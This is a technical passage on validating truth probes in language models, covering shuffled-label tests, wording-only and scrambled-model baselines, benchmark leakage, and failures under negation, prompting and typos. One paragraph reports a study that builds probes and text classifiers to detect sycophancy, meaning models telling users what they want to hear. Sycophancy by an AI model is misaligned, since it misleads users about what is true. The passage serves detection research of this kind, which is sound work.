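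Activations early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by detecting the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position in different chains. Each position kept its success rate, but the labels no longer showed which activations had recovered the answer. For comparison, they gave every position one fixed random label, following Hewitt and Liang. The table gives average AUCs over the 25 tasks.

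| Model and layer | Real labels | Shuffled within positions | One random label per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.599 |

Position alone raises AUC by 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so it explains little of the real score. Selectivity against the within-position shuffle averages 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, and it is positive in every task for both models. Selectivity against fixed position labels is lower, at 0.221 and 0.197, because a probe that can decode the exact position can predict those labels perfectly. Under the within-position shuffle, position gives only a success rate, so the two selectivities measure different things even though both are differences in AUC.

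The weakest case was Qwen on questions about causes, where the AUC with the real labels was 0.524. Its selectivity was 0.042 against the within-position shuffle and −0.021 against the fixed labels. The within-position shuffle mixes the labels of easy and hard questions, so a probe that detects questions on which most activations recover the answer would also beat it. Comparing activations only within the same question would test for this.

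The simplest restricted shuffle for truth probes swaps labels within each true-false pair, as Vicidomini did. This preserves the balance of true and false statements for every topic and entity. But these swaps don't change the label-free axis, so for that axis the test covers the choice of layer but not the fitting.

If statements are not paired, the researcher can shuffle labels within topics or within groups of similar length. *Learning to Read Out* matched words on several properties at once, including frequency, length and capitalisation. Narrow groups preserve more of the unwanted links but leave fewer ways to rearrange the labels. Shuffling changes nothing in a group that has only one statement or in which every statement is true.

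The average of a restricted null can be far above 0.5. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors of harmful requests on pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and measured the share of pairs in which the harmful request scored higher. It then matched each harmful request with a random harmless one from the same category, 10,000 times. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the real pairs scored 0.929 and the random pairs averaged 0.880 (p = 0.0504). The real score is 0.43 above chance but only 0.05 above the random-pair average. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower real score, 0.829, but a larger margin over random pairs, 0.117.

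### A shortcut for thousands of refits

Refitting a probe 1,000 times at 16 layers takes 16,000 fits, before any tuning. For some probes, *Excess Separability* avoids nearly all of this work. It uses ridge regression, which fits the labels, written as +1 and −1, by least squares with a penalty λ on the weights. Let X be the matrix of training activations, with one row per statement, and y the list of labels. The weights are

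w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Multiplying the matrix of test activations, Z, by these weights gives the test scores:

Zw = Hy, where H = Z(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

H doesn't depend on the labels, so the researcher can compute it once per layer and multiply it by each shuffled y to get exactly the scores of a refitted probe. With 800 training and 200 test statements, H has 160,000 entries, so 1,000 shuffles at 16 layers take about 2.6 billion multiplications, which takes seconds on a laptop. If there are fewer training statements than dimensions, the equivalent formula H = ZXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ is faster, because it inverts an 800 × 800 matrix instead of a 4,096 × 4,096 one.

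The difference-of-means probe allows the same shortcut. Its test scores are ZXᵀc, where c holds 1/n₁ for each training statement labelled true and −1/n₀ for each labelled false, and a shuffle changes only c. For both probes, the shortcut still works if the activations are centred and rescaled without using the labels.

Logistic regression has no such shortcut, because its weights are not a fixed matrix times the labels. A researcher who uses the shortcut should also fit the real probe with ridge regression, since shuffled ridge scores do not give a null distribution for a logistic probe. The shortcut also assumes a fixed λ. If the labels influence the choice of λ, the researcher can compute one H for each candidate value and repeat the choice within every shuffle.

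### What to report

Readers need to know what the researcher shuffled (rows, facts or pairs), whether this included the test labels, and any restriction on the shuffle. They also need the number of shuffles, the number of layers and the rule for choosing among them. The 95th percentile and the highest shuffled score show how high scores can get by chance. The average doesn't show this, because for a single layer it is close to 0.5 whatever the size of the test set. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, reports a measured shuffled score beside every probe AUC. It also reports the score at layer 0, where every example has the same activation at the chosen token and the AUC must be exactly 0.500.

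If the real score does not beat the shuffled-label scores, how to interpret this depends on the size of the test set. With 100 true and 100 false statements and a layer chosen in advance, a probe needs a true AUC of about 0.60 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. Hai and Li recommend calling a negative result "underpowered" when the sample is too small, because it is weak evidence about what the model represents.

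With invented numbers, a complete report could read: "The probe had an AUC of 0.78 on 100 held-out facts, each in one true and one false version (95% interval 0.71 to 0.84, from resampling facts). We used 100 other facts to choose one of 16 layers. For each of 1,000 shuffles, we randomly swapped labels within pairs in the training, layer-selection and test data, then refitted the probe and chose the layer again. The shuffled AUCs had a mean of 0.50, a 95th percentile of 0.57 and a maximum of 0.63. None reached the real AUC (p = 1/1,001)."

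## Comparing the probe with baselines that do not know the facts

A classifier that uses no activations can pass the shuffled-label test. Suppose a text classifier labels number comparisons such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-two" by adding up weights for their words and two-word phrases. A positive score means true and a negative score means false. Each tens word has a weight equal to its digit, so "eighty" adds 8 and "fifty" adds 5. Each phrase made of "than" and a tens word has a weight of minus twice the digit, so "than fifty" adds −10. The example scores 8 + 5 − 10 = 3, or true. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" scores 6 + 7 − 14 = −1, or false. The score is always the first tens digit minus the second, and smaller weights on the units can break ties in the same way.

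On held-out statements, this classifier would score almost perfectly with real labels and average an AUC of 0.5 with shuffled ones. Shuffling also breaks the link between wording and label, so a probe can beat the shuffled score by a wide margin while relying only on wording.

### The wording-only baseline

Garg's wording-only baseline is a text classifier trained on the real labels. Its features are single words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters (n-grams), weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to those that occur in many statements. Garg fitted a linear classifier, two kinds of decision-tree classifier and a neural network, chose among them on validation data taken from the training set, and scored the chosen one once on the test set. The baseline needs no access to the language model, so anyone can compute it for a published probe if the statements, labels and split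 are public.

The baseline is not a limit on what the text determines, since a person with an atlas could label every city statement correctly. It measures what a classifier without pretrained knowledge can learn from the training statements. These are the results on Marks and Tegmark's datasets, where chance is about 0.50:

| Dataset | Baseline accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
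| Negated cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Spanish translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Larger than | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Smaller than | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Conjunctions | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Disjunctions | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Assorted claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| CounterFact | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 |

The baseline scores near chance on the cities dataset, so balancing the countries worked. On the two number-comparison datasets, the wording alone is almost enough to tell true statements from false ones, so even a high score from a probe trained and tested on either one is little evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording.

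Both city results are slightly below 0.50. This may be noise, but Garg split the statements at random, which allows the same opposite-label leak that pushed Yen's probe below chance. The baseline, like the probe, should be tested on a fact-level split.

### The headroom score

The same probe accuracy means more when the baseline is low. Garg therefore expresses a probe's result as a share of the headroom, the gap between the baseline and the best possible score:

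headroom score = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the text classifier, and 1 means that it reaches the ceiling. Garg cannot estimate the ceiling for truth and sets it to 1. If the real ceiling is lower, a positive score is too low. But a better text classifier would raise the baseline and lower the score, so the result is approximate.

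Wording cues from one dataset often fail on another, so transfer is a better test than a new split of the same data. Garg trained the baseline on one set of statements, tested it unchanged on another, and compared its accuracy with the accuracies Marks and Tegmark had published for difference-of-means probes on LLaMA-2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Baseline | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B | Headroom score, 13B and 70B |
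|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 and 0.94 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 and 0.98 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 | not computed |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 | not computed |

For the first row, the headroom score is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.48 / 0.51, or about 0.94. Across the baseline's 95% interval, 0.44 to 0.55, the score varies only between 0.95 and 0.93. Number words evidently don't help a text classifier with Spanish vocabulary, so wording is a poor explanation for the probes' success in the first two rows. Text probability is still a possible explanation, because this baseline has no language model to compute it.

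In the last two rows, the baseline falls below chance because the cues it learned now indicate the opposite label. The weights that detect a larger first number give the right answer for "larger than" statements but the wrong one for every "smaller than" statement, so the accuracy is 0.00. The negated city statements repeat the original ones with "not" inserted and the label flipped. The decision-tree classifier that Garg's procedure selected had memorised some city-country pairs, so it got their negations wrong. A linear classifier scored 0.47 on these statements.

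The headroom score makes no sense for a baseline that scores below chance. For the 70-billion-parameter model on "smaller than", the formula would give (0.55 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.55, even though the probe barely beats guessing. Garg instead compares the raw accuracies with the baseline and with chance. The smaller model's number probe gets almost every statement wrong, as does the text classifier, and the larger model's city probe (0.37) is close to the baseline (0.35). These probes may still detect more than wording. A probe that tracks whether a city and a country belong together would also get negated statements backwards, but it would need some knowledge of geography.

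The score is also unstable when the baseline is very high. With a baseline of 0.99, an accuracy of 1.00 gives a headroom score of 1 and an accuracy of 0.98 gives −1. Garg had this problem with published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. Their accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98 when the model was asked about the user, but text classifiers reached 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the high baseline doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its user. When the text classifier was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. It had partly learned the first model's style, which could also happen with any truth dataset written by a language model.

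In two other studies, whether probes beat the baseline depended on exactly what they predicted. For the coordinates of places around the world, the spelling of the names alone gave an R² of 0.61, but the probes recovered 70% to 77% of the headroom. For places in New York City, spelling gave 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, scores that could reflect borough names in the text. In the other study, which used a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, a linear probe for the colour on each square had an accuracy of 0.74. This was below the 0.80 of a baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores all later flips. When squares were instead labelled as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, the probe reached 0.99 and the baseline 0.81.

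The ceiling also matters when a probe is tested on new data. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which the baseline and ceiling can be calculated exactly. On noisier data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the headroom score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data contained less information, and the network represented about the same share of it. A truth probe may similarly score lower on a new dataset because the model has learned fewer of the facts, and a score calculated with a fixed ceiling of 1 would not show this.

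### When the probe only just beats the text

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes with text classifiers for detecting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The text classifiers had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.97. The probes' AUCs were higher by 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and by 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. The paper concludes that the probes, particularly in Llama, capture at least a little information that the text alone does not provide. The probes could also have scored higher because activations can reflect word order and meaning that a count of text fragments misses.

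Comparing two scores can also hide what the activations add, because a probe and a text classifier might both score 0.80 by getting different statements right. Conditional probing trains one classifier on the text features and another on the text features plus the activations, then measures the gain. In Garg's Othello experiment, adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 when the labels were colours and by +0.18 when the labels were relative to the player.

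### What benchmarks give away

Researchers who train truth probes on existing benchmarks also inherit the benchmarks' wording patterns. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in 14 benchmarks, using a classifier that is given six features of each answer but not the question. The features are whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length, its average word length and how often it repeats words.

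The current version of TruthfulQA pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of 790 questions. Logistic regression on the six features had an AUC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 0.689, with both answers to a question kept on the same side of the split. Without the two negation features, the AUC was 0.592. The word "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones, partly because the questions are about misconceptions and the truth is often that nothing happens. A probe trained on these answers can learn to detect negation instead of truth.

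The problem was much worse on HaluEval QA, a set of correct and made-up answers, where a baseline that does not know the facts reached an AUC of 0.973. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, the baseline reached an AUC of 0.821, and length alone gave 0.710.

To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most strongly followed the classifier's pattern and refitted the classifier, until its AUC was no higher than 0.53. They then restored any pair that did not push the AUC back over that limit. This left 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. Only 1 of 10 politics questions and 3 of 16 nutrition questions remained.

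They then trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using the full set, the cleaned set or random subsets of 476 pairs. The test was 131 new pairs with the usual pattern reversed, so that the incorrect answers were long, hedged and negative and the correct ones short and positive. The table shows how often five of the nine classifiers chose the correct answer:

| Model | Full set | Random 476 pairs | Cleaned 476 pairs |
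|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.450 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.332 | 0.580 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.618 | 0.456 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.492 | 0.573 |

Cleaning raised accuracy for eight of the nine models, and five of the gains were statistically significant. The random subsets did not produce similar gains, so the improvement came from which pairs were removed. On another 131 pairs, written without instructions to create or reverse the pattern, cleaning made no significant difference for any model.

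Even after cleaning, the Llama classifier was wrong more often than right on the reversed pairs. It may still rely on the six features or on related cues that those features don't capture. Namjoo and colleagues warn that a low score for their classifier does not prove that a benchmark is free of leaks.

### Scrambled and untrained models

Another baseline keeps the probe but replaces the language model with one that has learned nothing. The researcher either gives the network new random weights or scrambles the trained ones, which preserves many of their statistical properties. If the probe still scores well, its score comes from the tokens and the network's architecture rather than from anything the model learned.

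*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods appeared to show a dead fish responding to photographs. The paper compares probes on BERT, an early language model, with probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random copies only at the middle layers.

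A comparison with a randomised model tests the effect of training only the parts that were randomised. In the same paper's experiment on the coordinates of places, the baseline kept a small model's trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through the random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which shows that the trained layers add something to the token vectors. Randomising the token vectors as well would have tested the effect of training as a whole.

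The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This doesn't work as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe's accuracy, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same score.

A classifier that uses only simple features can be a stronger baseline than an untrained network. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) tested whether a probe could tell from activations that one of an AI agent's actions depends on an earlier one. The probe had an AUC of 0.869 on the trained model and 0.755 on an untrained copy, while a classifier that saw only the positions of the actions reached 0.792. Using the untrained copy as the only baseline would have overstated the trained model's advantage.

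The headroom formula also works with this kind of baseline. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent who did what to whom, using an untrained model as the baseline and a fully fine-tuned one as the ceiling.

In the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks tried scrambled weights on true and false statements. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" before the rest. In LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes predicted with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their exclusive or, or XOR), although the model has no obvious use for this information.

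A linear probe cannot compute an XOR perfectly from two directions, one for each property, for the same reason that a straight line cannot separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. It can get 75% accuracy by detecting whether at least one property is present, which gives the wrong answer only when both are. A large network might also produce the XOR by accident as it mixes its inputs, so Marks scrambled the weights within each part of the model and ran the probes again.

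Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the scrambled model, because each word always enters the network as the same vector. The XOR probe no longer beat 75%, and probes could not read the truth of the statements at all. The result for truth agrees with the n-gram baseline on the cities data, where simple word cues were also not enough. Some probes on the scrambled model fell below 50%, which Marks attributed to the random split. If a balanced dataset has five true and five false statements about India, a training set with more of the true ones leaves more of the false ones for testing.

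Scrambling the model shows that the XOR depends on what the model learned, but not that the model computes it for a purpose. One commenter objected that training builds general representations that suit many tasks, so the XOR could be a by-product that a scrambled model would not be expected to have. Another found that random networks can make XORs readable if their inputs repeat the same information many times. A third, using a different model and product reviews, had so far found no more than 75% accuracy.

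If a probe works on the trained model but fails on the scrambled one, it detects something the model learned, though that could be a property other than truth.

| Baseline | What a clear lead over it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck, including luck in choosing a layer | Anything that goes with truth in the data |
| N-grams, same dataset | Words and phrases that the text classifier can use | Subtler wording patterns, text probability |
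| N-grams, transferred to another dataset | Wording cues that carry over between the two | Other properties that carry over, such as text probability |
| Six surface features | Simple cues from negation, hedging and length | All other wording |
| Scrambled or untrained weights | Information available without training | Anything the model learned that goes with truth |

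## Testing negated and reworded statements

A probe can beat all of these baselines and still work only on sentences built like its training sentences. Researchers can check for this by keeping the probe fixed and changing the statements. Negation is a good first change because inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth while changing almost none of its other wording. A probe that responds only to whether a city and a country belong together will therefore label true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

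### The first clear failure

Levinstein and Herrmann trained their rebuilt classifiers on LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers. The classifiers were small non-linear networks that read the activation at the last word. In the first test, they trained the classifiers on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about a seventh, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For the second test, they added the affirmative statements about the test topic and the negated statements about one other topic to the training data. The table gives the accuracies.

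| Test statements | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Six other topics | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Negated facts | Six other topics | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Negated facts | All seven topics and negated companies | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | Six other topics | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Negated companies | Six other topics | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
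| Negated companies | All seven topics and negated facts | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

When the probes are trained on affirmative statements, five of the six accuracies on negations are below 0.5. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would call every negated statement false and score about 0.5, because about half of them are true. A probe with an accuracy of 0.373 mislabels about 63% of the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly broader contexts.

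The second test was a weaker remedy than it seems. For the negated facts, the training data had about 16,000 affirmative statements and only 550 negated ones (3%). The training data also included the affirmative version of every test statement, with the opposite label. The same leak pushed Yen's probe below chance, so the extra statements may have hurt as well as helped.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, the label-free method, on pairs made of a statement and its negation, and accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had learned to detect the word "not" instead of truth. Subtracting the average activation of the affirmative statements and of the negated statements from their respective groups is meant to prevent this. With a linear probe, it would make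 the two groups' average scores before the sigmoid equal, but these probes had a hidden layer and could use other differences between the groups.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with a second direction. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, which covers one topic and contains either only affirmative or only negated statements. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.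 Bürger and colleagues fit both vectors to the real activations by least squares.

According to the formula, true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and true and false negated statements by 2(t_G − t_P). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore has the direction 2(t_G + t_P). The gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is

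2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

On negated statements, the probe classifies correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they have equal length, and swaps true and false if t_P is longer. This holds whatever the angle between the two vectors.

For a numerical example, let t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and μ = (0, 0):

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, training on both |
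|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Lima is in Chad | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Lima is not in Chad | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Lima is not in Peru | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

Training on affirmative statements alone gives the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). This direction ranks the affirmative statements perfectly but reverses the order of the negated ones, with an AUC of 0 on the negated ones. When the training data contain both kinds, the average activation is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. The direction is then (2, 0), which ranks all four statements correctly. The same results hold for other cities if their activations follow the same formula.

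The example also shows why a researcher should report the AUC for affirmative and negated statements separately. If the four statements form one test set, the probe trained on affirmative statements orders three of the four true-false pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.75. That looks like the score of a mediocre probe, even though this probe ranks the affirmative statements perfectly and the negated ones in reverse.

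### How many negated statements the training data need

Suppose a share q of the training statements are affirmative and the rest are negated, with as many true as false statements in each group. The difference-of-means direction is then 2[t_G + (2q − 1)t_P], so the unwanted t_P term disappears only when q is 1/2. In the example, the probe ranks negated statements correctly only if more than 37.5% of the training statements are negated (q < 0.625). With 3% negated, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test on facts, it would still rank negated statements in reverse.

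Logistic regression may need fewer negations than the difference of means because it is fitted to separate the training statements. In the noise-free example, a single negated pair is enough for unpenalised logistic regression to find the direction (1, 0). A strong penalty makes it behave more like the difference of means, so equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements are the safest choice for either probe.

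Bürger and colleagues tested this kind of training data on six topics, using activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from five topics and tested on both kinds from the sixth. Logistic regression averaged 94.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the method they designed around t_G and 82.3% for contrast-consistent search. The ordinary probe did as well as the specialised one, which suggests that the balanced training data fixed the problem. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes trained on cities and negated cities did well on negated translations.

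Affirmative and negated statements also need slightly different thresholds. Bürger and colleagues therefore add a direction that separates the two kinds of statement and fit the threshold in the resulting two-dimensional space.

Marks and Tegmark's number probes showed that opposites can cause the same trouble as "not". In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along t_G but not along t_P, so the model does not seem to treat either as a negation. Bürger and colleagues' method, trained on affirmative and negated statements about other topics, classified them with 98% and 97% accuracy. Logistic regression reached 90% and 87%, and both figures varied by about 14 points between training samples.

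### Statements joined by "and" or "or"

Bürger and colleagues then asked whether "and" and "or" statements would require further directions. They averaged the activations for each dataset and truth value and measured how much of the variation between these averages lay along each main axis. For affirmative statements alone, one axis accounted for about 60%. With negated statements added, two axes together accounted for more than 60%, and adding "and" and "or" statements produced no noticeable third axis. Adding negated statements to the training data also improved the ranking of "and" and "or" statements, while adding "and" and "or" statements to it helped little.

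The scores on these statements were lower, however. After training on affirmative and negated statements, the method of Bürger and colleagues averaged 75.1% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression and 69.7% for contrast-consistent search. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They count any AUC above 0.5 as a success, and their probes met this threshold for both kinds of statement on all six topics, though the results for "or" were clearly weaker on three of them.

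That standard is too low for statements joined by "and" or "or". In an "and" dataset, each part is true with probability 0.71, so that 50% of the whole statements are true. A probe that responds only to the second part would classify every true statement correctly, along with the 59% of false statements whose second part is false. Its accuracy and AUC would both be about 0.79. In most of the "or" datasets, at most one of the two options is correct, and the correct one comes second 50% of the time, so the same probe would score 0.75. The 75.1% accuracy is no better than this, so it is weak evidence that the direction reflects the truth of the whole statement. A stricter test would compare only statements whose second parts have the same truth value.

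### Does the fault lie with the probe or the model?

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation of the negation failure. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of the same statements in eight models:

| Model | Topics out of six with AUC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
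| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The type of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough, and that only more capable models have a truth direction that is consistent under negation.

The trend is suggestive, but the test has weaknesses. Every test statement had its affirmative version in the training data with the opposite label, which could lower the scores. An AUC of 0.51 counts as a success and one of 0.49 as a failure. Marks and Tegmark also found the opposite, as their probe for cities did much worse on negated cities in the larger of their two models.

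A probe trained directly on negated statements can show whether the model holds information about their truth. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both linear and non-linear probes separated true from false negated statements as well as they did for the original statements. The information was therefore available in this model, and the problem was in applying a direction learned from affirmative statements to negated ones. Under the two-direction account, both sides can be partly right, because the lengths of t_G and t_P depend on the model, while distinguishing the two directions depends on the training data the researcher chooses.

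### The same probe at different layers

Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, so their results don't show whether an effect comes from the model or the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes for city statements tend to rate true negated statements as false and false ones as true in layers 4 to 10, but their accuracy recovers in the middle layers.

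To find out why, they measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along t_P and t_G. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 0.38 of it and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounts for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounts for more than t_P, whose share is falling. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, and the formula for the score gap predicts a reversal at layer 7, a result near chance at layer 12 and a working probe from about layer 16. This fits the pattern Poulis and colleagues found.

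Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional structure is a passing stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Bao and colleagues read the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, close to the point where the two directions are equally strong. Their partial success with this model may therefore come from the choice of layer. Testing the missing topics at layer 16 or later would show whether it does.

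To avoid choosing a layer where the probe reverses, a researcher can include negations of separate validation facts in the data used to choose it. Deeper layers can also reduce the need for negated training data. In the numerical example, shortening t_P from (0, 2) to (0, 0.5) lets the probe trained on affirmative statements rank the negated ones correctly. But the evidence that probes recover in deeper layers comes from statements about cities, all negated with "not", in fairly small models.

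### Instructions in the prompt

Poulis and colleagues compared bare and prompted statements and found that the direction also changes when the prompt asks the model to judge the statement. The exact instruction mattered much less. Prompts that asked whether the statement was correct, whether it was TRUE or FALSE, or whether the model was able to evaluate it gave closely aligned directions.

These prompts put a question before the statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the cue, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they kept the cue but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright.", the direction moved further from the one for bare statements, but not as far as with both the question and the cue. The large change therefore seems to need both an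 instruction to judge the statement and a point where the model is expected to answer.

A probe trained on bare statements can have a much lower AUC on prompted ones. For simple and negated city statements, AUC fell sharply in some layers and only slightly in others. The obvious remedy is to train on the prompt format the probe will be used on. Training on several formats might also work, but the study did not test this.

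Instructions can also help a probe carry over to other tasks. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUC of 0.96 on plain, negated and joined city statements. Adding an instruction to both the training and test prompts raised this to 1.0. Probes trained on two-step sums carried over only weakly without an instruction, but had an average AUC of 0.96 with one. The two replacement sentences did not have this effect. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes trained on counting tasks. Instructions did not make probes carry over to the harder factual tasks in any of the models.

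### Typos, word order and translation

Some rewordings make a statement's text unusual without changing whether it is true. Haller and colleagues tested ten models on four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's true/false statements. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, reordered the words in the style of the film character Yoda, or translated the statement into French or Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered text, so they tested whether truth can be read from the activations for unusual text, not whether a fixed direction transfers to it.

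They measured how unusual a text is by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear and non-linear probes had AUCs of at least 0.96 on the original true/false statements. The AUC fell as typos, stray punctuation or Yoda word order raised the perplexity, which is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20. Translation lowered the AUC even more without measurably raising the perplexity, so unusual text cannot fully explain the lower AUCs.

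Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of AUC against perplexity. The table shows some of these slopes for the non-linear probe, with the reported margins.

| Model | True/false statements | TruthfulQA | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | −0.44 ± 0.14 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
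| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

The paper concludes that probes degrade for every model and dataset. The Llama results support this, but the Gemma-3-4B slopes are all close to zero or positive, within their margins. The sizes of the slopes are also hard to interpret, because Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a slope standardised on both axes equals a correlation and cannot be below −1. The 70-billion-parameter model may look especially fragile partly because stronger models usually have lower perplexity. If its perplexities cover a narrower range, the same loss of AUC gives a steeper slope.

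Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only the questions that the model answered correctly. The AUC started higher but fell at least as steeply, so lack of knowledge does not explain the decline. Some of the decline may instead come from alterations that make the original label wrong or meaningless. For example, "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" is true, but a typo that changes 21 to 27 makes it false, and a typo in a city's name can make a statement impossible to judge. Checking a sample of altered statements by hand would show how often this happens.

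Training on more text altered in the same ways is unlikely to fully fix the problem, because these probes were already trained on altered text. Correcting the spelling or translating the statement back into English before running the model might help more, though the study did not test this. A probe trained on clean text will probably do no better on altered text than a probe trained on altered text, and may do much worse. The fixed probes of Mishra and colleagues also had lower AUC on new writing styles.

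### Conversations that continue after the false statement

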